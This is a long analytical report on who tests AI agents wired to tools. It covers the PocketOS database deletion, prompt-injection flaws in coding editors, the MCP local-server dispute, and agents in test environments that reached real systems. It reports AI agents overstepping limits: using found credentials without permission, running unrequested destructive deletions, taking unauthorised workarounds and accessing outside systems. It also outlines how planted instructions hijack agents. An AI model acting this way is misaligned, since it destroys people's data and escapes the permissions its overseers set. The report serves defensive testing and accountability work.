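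The text of *SB 867* (GovBuddy, 2026) prohibits anyone from making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot. It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16, so listing a toy for ages 16 to 18 may not protect a seller who also advertises it for three-year-olds. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. The maker of a robot that forgets each prompt might argue that this definition excludes it, but that would be harder if the company markets the robot as a best friend.

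The act does not require anyone to test a toy, and its ban targets people who make or sell toys, so it probably doesn't cover a company that only supplies the model. The office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author, describes the four years as time for lawmakers to update the rules before these toys reach children. Federal action is less advanced. In a letter of 12 March 2026, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators supported the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companions and urged the commission to act against toy sellers that deceive customers.

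Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that the ban applies whatever safety measures a manufacturer takes, and so discourages investment in making these toys safer. Supporters of the ban can point to Alilo, whose bunny failed again a year after the company promised a review. But the objection has some merit for a company that does improve its product. Kumma did well in PIRG's 2026 conversation tests and Alilo's bunny did badly, yet it will probably be illegal to sell either toy in California from January.

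## What has gone wrong when agents were connected to tools?

A talking toy does harm mostly through what a child hears, but an agent connected to tools can also delete files, run programs and send data elsewhere, sometimes before anyone has looked at its output. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a small company's live database, with no attacker involved. Research on coding editors in 2025 and on the Model Context Protocol in 2026 showed what an attacker could do with products already in use, but not that anyone had done it.

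### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and had chosen Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company that ran the service the agent acted on. Anthropic was the model provider, Cursor's maker was the application builder and PocketOS was the deployer.

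On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the software for trying out changes before customers get them. It ran into a credential that did not match, then searched for an API token, which works like a password between programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed stored data to be deleted. Jer Crane, the founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

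The agent used the token to send Railway a request to delete a volume, the unit in which Railway stores a customer's data. This volume held the live database. Railway's API carried out the request without a confirmation step, and the volume's backups disappeared too. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping the firms reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

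When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, its reply listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that the user had not requested, and stated that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. News reports called this a confession, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation. The list is therefore weak evidence about why the agent sent the request. It is somewhat better evidence that the agent's instructions contained the rules, since Crane found that they matched Cursor's documented wording and PocketOS's own project rules.

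### Railway's missing undo

In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about how the deletion happened. Customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, the website for managing projects by hand, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts had always relied on the API to carry out any request with a valid token, and the agent's request looked just like theirs.

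Railway's staff knew about this difference. On 13 April, another customer had used the same API command to remove one of two conflicting volumes and picked the wrong one. The customer asked for help on Railway's forum (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*), and a Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and that its documentation warned of permanent deletion. The customer reported making the mistake personally, so people as well as agents could delete data this way without being able to undo it. Agents may run into such gaps more often, though. Abdelwahab writes that agents work faster than people, take more steps and often cannot tell a production system from a test one.

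PocketOS got its data back. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway kept separate "disaster backups" at another site, and that its chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data within an hour on Sunday evening. The article also reports that a three-month gap remained, but Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data, and Railway told Live Science that it had restored the data. The reported gap probably comes from the old backup that Crane first used. He wrote his widely quoted post before the recovery, so its description of the losses is out of date.

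Railway then changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's permissions clearer. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway and PocketOS were working to improve Railway's tools. None of these fixes changed the model or Cursor.

### Who was responsible for the deletion?

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the model's role for a later post. He quoted Cursor's documentation, which advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop actions damaging to production environments. He also cited a December 2025 incident in which the agent ran commands after the user told it not to run anything. A Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to stop the agent from making changes until the user approves.

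Neither Anthropic nor Cursor had made a public statement when The Deep Dive published its article. Live Science had asked Anthropic for comment and was awaiting a reply. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page lists Cursor as the developer involved, but the database uses such listings to sort incidents, not to assign fault.

Some people blamed PocketOS itself. In sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one user suggested that other customers should be fine if they didn't leave a production key in a random file. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames the loss on a decision to give the agent access to production code. "Decision" may be too strong, since Crane writes that PocketOS did not know the domain token could delete anything.

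Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane complains that customers could not restrict tokens by environment or by type of operation. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project or a single environment, but concedes that the easiest choice gave more access than the work required. But as he describes them, the ordinary tokens differed in which projects they covered, not in which operations they allowed. So Crane seems right that he could not have made a token that only managed domains.

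The loss depended on several choices by different companies.

| What contributed to the loss | Who could have changed it | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent a destructive request without asking | Anthropic and Cursor | Train the model to ask first, or block such requests until a person approves |
| The agent could read the token | PocketOS | Keep tokens out of files the agent can open |
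| The token covered the whole account | PocketOS and Railway | Choose a narrower token, and make that choice easier |
| The API deleted the volume at once | Railway | Use the same 48-hour delay as the dashboard |
| The backups disappeared with the volume | Railway and PocketOS | Delay their deletion, and keep a recent copy elsewhere |

Railway could make its changes for every customer and every agent at once, while PocketOS could protect only itself, and only after learning what the token allowed. This supports Crane's argument that the service carrying out an action should enforce the limits, because instructions to a model are only advisory. But his company had also gone three months without an outside backup, which would have been risky even without an agent.

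### What had the companies tested?

Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.6 for similar behaviour and published the results about two months before the deletion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model sometimes took credentials without permission when staff used it. In one case, it needed access to the code-hosting site GitHub, searched for a token and used one that it knew belonged to someone else. In another, it found a token for the messaging service Slack and posted a message from its user's account in a public channel.

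The company also ran more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, with an older model grading the results. Some involved risky operations such as deleting data volumes. In these, Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than its predecessor and warned users whose instructions would cause data loss. Adding an instruction to check with the user when uncertain noticeably improved its safety scores. At PocketOS, however, no user had given an instruction that would cause data loss.

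In other tests, Anthropic gave the model impossible tasks on a computer with a graphical interface. The model frequently used workarounds that nobody had authorised, even when its instructions discouraged this. Anthropic concluded that none of the problems was serious enough to affect the release.

A builder could have foreseen from these results that an agent using Opus 4.6 might pick up a stray token, but not what would happen next, because that depended on PocketOS's token and Railway's API.

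Railway had done some testing of its own. When Crane alerted Cooper to the deletion, Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible" and added, "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes tests for Railway's own agent, which holds destructive changes until the user has reviewed them. Cursor's agent did not go through Railway's agent, so this protection did not apply.

The same limitation applies to Railway's MCP server, which gives outside agents a fixed list of tools. An agent with access to the server may also have access to the user's files, and if it finds a token there, it can call the API directly, as happened at PocketOS. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed list makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue therefore seems too strong.

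None of the companies seems to have published a test of Cursor, Opus 4.6 and Railway's API together, and none has said it skipped one. The label for this combination is therefore "no test published". If Cooper meant the tests of Railway's own agent, those tests did not cover the failure.

Anthropic has since tested destructive actions more directly. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for the newer Claude Mythos Preview, reports two of these tests. In the first, on destructive actions in production systems, the failure rate fell from 25.0% for Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview. In the second, set in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. The 0.8% alone would therefore give a builder an incomplete picture of the model. The rates in the second test do not describe ordinary use,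 however, because the testers had written part of the model's earlier output for it.

### Old features in coding editors

In an earlier study, the security researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in Cursor and other AI coding editors over six months, The Hacker News (2025) reported that December. The other affected products included Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Twenty-four of the flaws had identifiers in CVE, a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Having an identifier does not mean that an attacker has used the flaw.

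The flaws combine prompt injection with legitimate editor features. Code editors have long been able to apply a project's settings, contact outside services and start other programs. These features are fairly safe when a trusted programmer decides what to open and change. But an agent in the editor may read web pages or code written by strangers. If it follows an instruction planted there, an ordinary feature can send private files to an attacker or run the attacker's program.

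Marzouk told The Hacker News he was most surprised that several of these attacks "affected each and every AI IDE tested" (an IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with other programming tools). Resilient Cyber, a newsletter that interviewed him, traces the flaws to a base layer the editors share. This would explain how the same attack could work on products from different companies.

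There was some evidence that each part was safe. Programmers had used the editors' features for years, and providers such as Anthropic test how well their models resist prompt injection in coding tasks. But for most of those years the editors had no agent, and the providers' tests did not cover each editor's settings. As with the office assistant, the danger came from how the parts were connected, because a stranger's text could reach an old feature through the agent.

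The makers of these editors are best placed to fix this, because they added an agent to software whose safety had depended on a human user. They may not be able to remove the old features, since many programmers rely on them, but they can require approval when an agent tries to use one, or block the agent's access to settings that can start other programs.

It's unclear what the makers tested before release. All the products in Marzouk's study were vulnerable, so their makers either didn't try this path or failed to find and close it. The evidence supports only the claim that the makers published no test, and only for the editors he examined. Still, at least eight products had such flaws, so it's hard to blame one careless company.

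Marzouk tested at the system level by attacking the finished editors with their agents switched on. Like Brave's researchers with Comet, he was an outsider testing products that had already reached users.

### The dispute over MCP's local connections

In April 2026, the security company OX Security published a similar finding about the Model Context Protocol. This time the two sides disagreed about whether there was a flaw.

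An application can connect to an MCP server over the internet or start one on the same computer. The local method is called STDIO, short for "standard input/output". The application starts the server by running a command stored in its settings. This is convenient for a programmer who wants to connect an agent to files on a laptop. It becomes dangerous if a stranger can change the command, because the application may run whatever program the stranger chooses.

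OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a design flaw in Anthropic's official software kits, which every application built on them inherits. The researchers tested finished products as well as the kits, and ran their own commands on six live platforms. They also reported several earlier flaws involving the same local method, including one in Cursor, which other people had found separately.

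OX asked Anthropic to change the kits. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected", which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* also reports. According to OX, Anthropic also said that the local method was a secure default and that developers were responsible for checking what goes into the command. OX, which disputed this position, is the only source for that further statement.

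ARMO, another security company, defended the design. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, ARMO argues that OX mistook normal operating system behaviour for a flaw in the protocol. Programmers already use commands such as "git clone" and "npm install" to fetch other people's code, and ARMO considers starting a local MCP server no more dangerous. It recommends that teams treat MCP servers as carefully as any other outside software.

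This is a good argument when a programmer chooses the command on their own computer. It doesn't excuse an application that lets a website visitor or a planted instruction determine the command, though the application's builder is then at least partly at fault, as Anthropic maintains. But so many builders made this mistake that the kits are probably too easy to misuse. OX can be right that a safer default would prevent a lot of harm even if Anthropic is right about how the method is supposed to work.

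OX suggests that the official kits should permit only approved commands, and claims this would instantly protect every product built on them. But each builder would first have to install the new version. An approved list may also not be enough, since OX got past the ones already in Upsonic and Flowise. A list in the official kits would therefore have to control more than the program's name.

### How the builders responded

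Of the ten products with CVE identifiers in OX's first list, three had a fix, one had added a warning, and OX marked the other six only as "reported". OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* also names thirteen projects whose maintainers treated the findings as expected behaviour. These include projects from Amazon and NVIDIA, as well as Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code. Some maintainers replied that their product is supposed to let users run code. Others argued that they supply only the connection and that developers who use it must secure their own applications. A third group said the code runs in a sandbox. OX accepts that this protects other users' data but notes that an attacker could still use the computer's processing power.

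Windsurf was the only coding editor in which OX's attack worked without any action by the user. The others ask the user to approve at least one step, so by their makers' standards they have no vulnerability. OX objects that users may approve a change without knowing what it contains. A system-level test could check what the approval screen shows and whether people understand it.

In two other products, DocsGPT and Letta, the settings page offered only internet connections, but the software behind it still accepted local ones, and OX was able to use them. Testing every option on the page would not have revealed this.

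To show how many people are at risk, OX gives its own estimates of more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. Patch Day Alert calls the download figure plausible but unverified. That figure is inflated in the same way as other MCP download counts, and a downloaded copy is vulnerable only if the product lets someone else influence the command. OX also has a commercial interest because it sells security software that now detects this problem.

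The label "no test published" again fits most of the affected products. The lists of approved commands in Upsonic and Flowise suggest that their builders had considered the danger, but are not evidence that the builders had tried to bypass them. Anthropic and OX agree on what the protocol's software does but disagree about who should prevent its misuse, so another test of the protocol would not settle their dispute.

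### Other deletions in 2026

Another company later lost data in the same way as PocketOS. In July 2026, the Russian security site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026), says that backups saved only part of the data and describes the incident as a lesson in the dangers of unlimited permissions. Opus 5 was a newer model than the one at PocketOS, so a better model had not removed the risk of confusing a test system with a live one.

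TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports another loss, in which Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to the mishandling of junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders. A program that mishandles a junction while deleting it can also delete the contents of the folder it points to.

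Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model inside it, so two companies were not leaving the testing to each other. The failure still involved another company's software, Microsoft Windows. Even a company that controls both the model and the agent has to choose which features of its customers' computers to include in its tests.

Agents have also caused damage outside software companies. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped the finished season of a television show. According to the report, months of work were lost and the show could not air. As at PocketOS, the agent had access to the one version people depended on.

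Neither these reports nor larger collections of incidents establish what anyone had tested beforehand. One such collection, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* by Cyera, which sells data security products, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. These cases show that the PocketOS incident was not isolated.

### What can publicised failures show?

In most of the cases with a known cause, the agent ran into a software feature that already existed. Railway's scripts depended on immediate deletion, programmers depended on their editors' automatic features, and Windows junctions are useful when a program handles them correctly. People had often managed the risks of these features through habit or knowledge that nobody had written into the software. For example, a programmer might know to use a certain token only for domains, even though the software accepts it for everything.

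This suggests that builders should pay particular attention to older features that an agent can now use, but it doesn't prove that most agent failures begin this way. Security researchers look for methods that work on many products, which naturally leads them to widely shared features. Reporters prefer sudden, dramatic losses, so an agent that slowly fills a database with small errors may get much less attention than one that empties it in nine seconds.

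Whether an incident becomes public also depends on whether someone is willing to talk about it. Crane published his account while his customers were in trouble and Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the data. A company that restored a backup might prefer not to tell its customers. There are therefore probably more cases than the known ones, and the known ones may be worse than is typical.

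Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate without the total number of tasks. Cyera's 188 cases would be about one in every 53,000 tasks if agents had performed 10 million, or one in every 5.3 million if they had performed a billion. Outsiders don't know which figure is closer. The rate would also differ greatly between an agent that only reads files and one that can delete a database.

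Even a low rate can produce incidents regularly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a disaster like the one at PocketOS requires an agent that acts without asking, a token within its reach, excessive permissions and a service with no undo. If each condition holds independently in one project out of ten, all four hold in one out of 10,000. Among a million projects, that is 100 potential disasters, even though nearly every customer would be right to think it won't happen to them. The number could be higher, because the conditions are probably not independent. A customer who leaves tokens in files may also be careless about permissions.

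In the same example, if every hosting service delayed deletions so that they could be undone, the fourth condition would never hold. All 100 projects would have time to recover their data, even if the agents behaved as before.

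## How can the combined product be tested, and who does it?

The deletion at PocketOS and the flaws in the coding editors each involved software from several companies. To find such failures, a tester has to follow a whole task from the user's request to its effect. For the office assistant, the tester would run it in a copy of an accountancy practice where mistakes do no harm. Large AI companies run such tests on their own products, and a pilot in Singapore suggests that organisations that don't train models can arrange them too.

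### Testing the office assistant

The builder can start by listing the assistant's layers and permissions. For each tool and stored password, it should note what the assistant could read or change, who could add text that the assistant reads, and whether anyone could undo the result. The list should include uses the builder never intended, such as the deletion that PocketOS's domain token allowed.

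The builder then writes down what each supplier assumes about how people will use its part. Some suppliers publish these assumptions. Anthropic, for example, advised users to avoid sites with financial, legal or medical information in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, its August 2025 announcement of a browser agent for 1,000 trial users. An accountancy practice would break that assumption in its routine work. Other assumptions are unwritten. The supplier of a mail connector may assume that a person reads each message before it goes out. The builder should turn any assumption it can't confirm into a test.

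Nobody is likely to test all 768 configurations from the earlier example, so the builder has to choose which to test. Sensible choices include the default settings, the settings most customers use, and the most permissive settings, with every tool on and approval off. The builder should also test sets of tools that together give the product access to private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out.

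The builder could choose which tasks to try by copying Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's AI products to find weaknesses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with the harm that could occur and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. For the practice, the harm might be a tax return sent to a stranger, an emptied mailbox, or a payment reminder sent to the wrong client.

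The tester then sets up an invented mailbox like the one described earlier and gives the assistant ordinary work, such as chasing an unpaid invoice. The tester can plant commands in an email's text, an attachment or a calendar invitation. Other emails contain only everyday sources of confusion, such as two clients with the same surname, because an assistant can do damage without an attacker.

During each run, software logs every tool call with its recipient and contents, and afterwards the tester compares the mailbox with its original state. To make leaks easy to spot, the tester can put a made-up account number in one client's file and search all outgoing messages for it. The log should also include messages that a filter blocked, because they would go out if a customer switched the filter off. The tester also needs to count completed tasks, because an assistant that refuses every request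 would leak nothing but be useless to customers.

The builder should decide what counts as a pass before seeing the results. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns against quietly changing the pass mark afterwards. It adds that a product with 99% accuracy may still be unacceptable if the other 1% of its answers are dangerous.

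A pass applies only to the version tested. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change to the model, instructions, architecture or integrations, and running a smaller set at regular intervals. For the office assistant, a new version of an outside supplier's mail tool would be enough to justify repeating the tests. Repeating them shows whether the change made anything worse, but the builder also needs to test with new attacks, because attackers will not keep using the old ones.

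### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the assistant completes n test runs without leaking anything. If it has a probability p of leaking in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. A common way to find the highest failure rate that is still plausible is to set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

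p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a tester would see 300 clean runs less than 5% of the time. But a rate just below 1% is still possible, and at that rate a product that carries out 10,000 tasks a day would fail on about 100 of them.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that rate, with 10,000 tasks |
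|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 3,100 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single failure raises the limit noticeably. One leak in 300 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. This is enough to find common faults, but 200 clean results are still consistent with a failure rate of 1.5%. Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 given in a footnote in the starter kit. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

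The formula also depends on the tester's choice of inputs. If all 300 runs use the same planted email, the result mostly describes how the assistant responds to that email. The runs need to resemble the variety of work the assistant will do for customers.

Even then, the limit is more useful for accidents than for attacks, because attackers choose their emails and can reword the ones that fail. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The builder therefore needs both a fixed set of emails and a person or program that changes its attacks in response to what the assistant does.

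### Is the test copy really separate?

A test environment connects a model to tools, permissions and a network, so it is also an integrated system and can fail in the same ways. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests that involved another company's evaluation environment, then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

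Anthropic explained in its September assessment of these incidents that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard in tests of hacking ability. Leaving the safeguards off would probably have been harmless in a sealed environment, but the live connection made it dangerous.

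The problem was also hard to find afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's automated search of 141,000 test transcripts missed a fourth case, and that the company found no others after widening the search to 481 million transcripts. Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident that summer, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. A check for accidental connections would not have prevented that incident.

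For the office assistant, the tester should block outside connections at the network level, because telling the model that the mailbox is fake does not stop a message from leaving. Before the first run, the tester can use a short script to check that an email to an outside address fails to send. The test copy should contain no working passwords from the real practice.

The opposite mistake, passing an unsafe assistant, is easier to overlook. If the send tool in the copy is broken, or the log doesn't record what it sends, the assistant will appear safe whatever it does. The tester can check for this by deliberately sending the made-up account number through the tool. If the log doesn't record it, a clean result is not evidence that the assistant is safe.

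### What companies have found in their own products

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), one of the few system cards for an agent, reports how often the agent resisted planted instructions. When the agent read synthetic web pages as text, it ignored the planted instructions or attempts to steal data in 99.5% of cases. With its visual browser, it resisted 95% of attacks based on scenarios from earlier red teaming. But it resisted only 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation, and 67% of those in which it would first have to fetch the data. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, resisted 75% of this last kind of attack. The office assistant faces the same kind when an email tells it to find client files and forward them.

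OpenAI notes that these scores cover only the model's behaviour, not the product's full set of defences, which also included filters, limits on network access and requests for the user's confirmation. So even a product's own system card can include model-level results. The agent asked for confirmation before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. It also passed all eight tasks in which it might have shared sensitive data by mistake, but by the earlier calculation, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% on similar tasks.

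OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how an outside team found a failure that depended on the whole product. The team, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), discovered two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent. At first, the testers thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But when they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, they got past those protections about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A team testing only the software, or only the model, could easily have decided that nothing needed urgent fixing.

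Anthropic has published test results for its browser agent with and without added protections. In a 2025 trial, it used 123 test cases from 29 attack scenarios and let the agent act without asking for approval. In one successful attack, an email that seemed to come from an employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and the agent deleted the user's emails. New safeguards stopped this attack and roughly halved the attacks' overall success rate. Anthropic reported further tests in 2026 in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

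| Test | What the testers attacked | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | Browser agent before the new safeguards | 23.6% |
| 2025 trial | Browser agent with the new safeguards | 11.2% |
| 2026, stronger attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 17.6% |
| 2026, stronger attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| 2026, stronger attacks | Claude Opus 5 alone | 3.8% |
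| 2026, stronger attacks | Claude Opus 5 with current safeguards | 0% |
| 2026, stronger attacks | Claude Fable 5 with current safeguards | 0.3% |

The two years' rates cannot be compared directly, because Anthropic retired its earlier test once no attacks succeeded against its newer models. In the 2026 test, changing the model made the largest difference. The older safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5. The current safeguards stopped the remaining attacks on Opus 5, and they include a program that scans web content for planted instructions and another that compares each action with the user's request. A builder who connects Opus 5 to their own browser tool may not get the same protection.

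After the 2025 trial, Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without complete protection. The newer figures partly ease that concern, but Anthropic's announcement omits the number of attacks in the 2026 test, so readers can't estimate how far above 0% the true rate might be. Anthropic also expects prompt injection to keep changing as attackers adapt.

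Microsoft has tested the widest range of products. By October 2024, its red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 models and products, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. They found that products built on the same model can be vulnerable to very different attacks, and that an attack on a model may not work on a finished product. In one operation, the testers planted text that made a product write a script calling the product's internal functions, then ran the script to extract private user data. They could not have found this attack by questioning the model alone.

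### Singapore's pilot

The companies above control much of the product they test, and often the model as well, so a pilot in Singapore gives better evidence about organisations with less control. IMDA and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the pilot in February 2025. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how it matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The named participants include a hospital, an airport operator and two banks. The pilot required an outside organisation to test the application, not just the underlying model.

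At Changi General Hospital, the application summarised patients' medical reports and recommended follow-up care. The hospital first compared the final output with a medical expert's answer. According to AI Verify Foundation, the testing firm Softserve then added two checks. It compared the facts the model had taken from the reports with the expert's list, then used a standard decision tree to see whether those facts led to the same recommendation. These checks could catch cases where the recommendation was correct but based on a wrong fact, since the same kind of error might lead to a wrong recommendation for another patient.

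Another participant was CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that uses an AI agent to check suspected scams and false claims sent over WhatsApp. The testing firm Advai tried 300 attack samples from one public collection and 100 from another, then added 386 prompts that people wrote for this service. IMDA reports that the public collections gave broad coverage but the custom attacks were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate. Advai could also refine its attacks because it knew how the agent passed work from one step to the next.

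Finding realistic data was the most common difficulty, and 13 of the 17 organisations called it a major challenge. Most participants made their own test sets instead of using ready-made ones. The office assistant's builder would have the same problem, because a real practice could not hand over its clients' mail without permission.

The pilot also provides limited evidence about agents. AI Verify Foundation reports that relatively few of the 17 applications used agents, and that a person was involved in the work in 12 of them. Sixteen were already in use, although seven of those were in beta or available only to a limited group. The outside tests therefore mostly came after release, though someone may have tested the applications earlier. Organisations that volunteer for outside testing are probably more careful than average.

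Singapore has continued the work through the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025 and which the OECD lists as a permanent successor. The 2026 starter kit covers five risks, including data leaks and hostile prompts, but leaves methods for agents to later versions. A separate Singapore framework covers agents. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* summarises its advice to test whether an agent completes tasks, follows policies and uses its tools correctly. The framework was updated with case studies in May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*.

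### Could an independent builder do the same?

Builders who don't own the model have three main objections to testing the combined product: they can't see inside the model, they can't afford the work, and there are too many configurations.

A builder can do useful testing without full access to the model. Attacks that use the model's internal calculations to find inputs that make it misbehave usually require full access, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods, such as hand-written prompts, often work as well or better. The builder can run these through the same API its product uses. Microsoft offers its testing software, PyRIT, as open source, and IMDA's recommended tests are gradually becoming available in a free toolkit called Moonshot.

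Special access helps testers find subtler failures. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. OpenAI says this helped the institute find failures that would have been much harder for attackers without such access to find. OpenAI also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. An ordinary builder has no such exemption, so it should ask the provider before sending thousands of attacks through the account that its customers depend on.

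A builder that finds a weakness can remove a permission, require approval or add a filter. It can't retrain the model, but it can report the attack to the provider. Anthropic adds successful attacks to the collection it uses for training, though this helps only future versions of the model.

The provider can make the builder's work easier without testing every product. Goemans and colleagues accept that the number and variety of downstream companies make it hard to govern them all. They suggest that model developers publish detailed model cards and explain the purpose and limits of their tests. The details matter because results can differ widely by type of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that one version of GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the instructions, and on 3.77%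 of attacks hidden in material that an agent processed. A builder whose product reads strangers' mail would badly underestimate the risk if it saw only the first figure.

The cost of testing depends mostly on how much staff time it takes. Suppose each run of the office assistant costs 50 cents in model fees. Then 300 runs would cost $150, but reading the logs at five minutes each would take 25 hours. A script can search the outgoing messages for the made-up account number, so a person needs to read only the unclear cases. Many participants in Singapore used another model to grade answers, and the AI Verify Foundation considers this unavoidable for some judgements, such as whether a summary is complete. It cautions that people need to check these graders carefully, and that organisations tend to underestimate how much of their experts' time testing takes.

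Software testers can partly solve the problem of too many configurations with a design called a covering array. For the eight optional tools in the earlier example, 12 sets are enough to include every combination of on and off settings for any three tools, so the builder doesn't need to test all 256 sets. With three models, the builder would test 36 configurations instead of 768.

| Approach | Configurations | Runs, at 300 each | Model fees, at 50 cents a run |
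|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings only | 1 | 300 | $150 |
| Every combination of three tools | 36 | 10,800 | $5,400 |
| Every configuration | 768 | 230,400 | $115,200 |

The 36 configurations would include every dangerous trio of tools, but they could miss a problem that needs four tools or a particular approval setting. The builder can also sell fewer configurations. If customers can't turn off approval while both the mail tool and the send tool are on, the builder no longer has to show that this combination is safe. Some customers would find the product less convenient, but the builder could offer the setting after testing it.

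This makes a useful first test feasible for a firm of eight people, though not free. Even a few dozen whole tasks, run with the riskiest settings, could reveal a common fault. The builder would still need outside help to test against skilled attacks, and more runs before it could claim that failures are rare.

### How older industries test bought-in parts

Carmakers have long bought parts from companies that don't know which vehicle will contain them. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop such a part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier states its assumptions about the vehicle and about the safety requirements the part will have to meet. The company that builds the part into a vehicle then has to verify those assumptions. If they don't hold, someone has to change the part or the vehicle, or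 show that the difference is safe.

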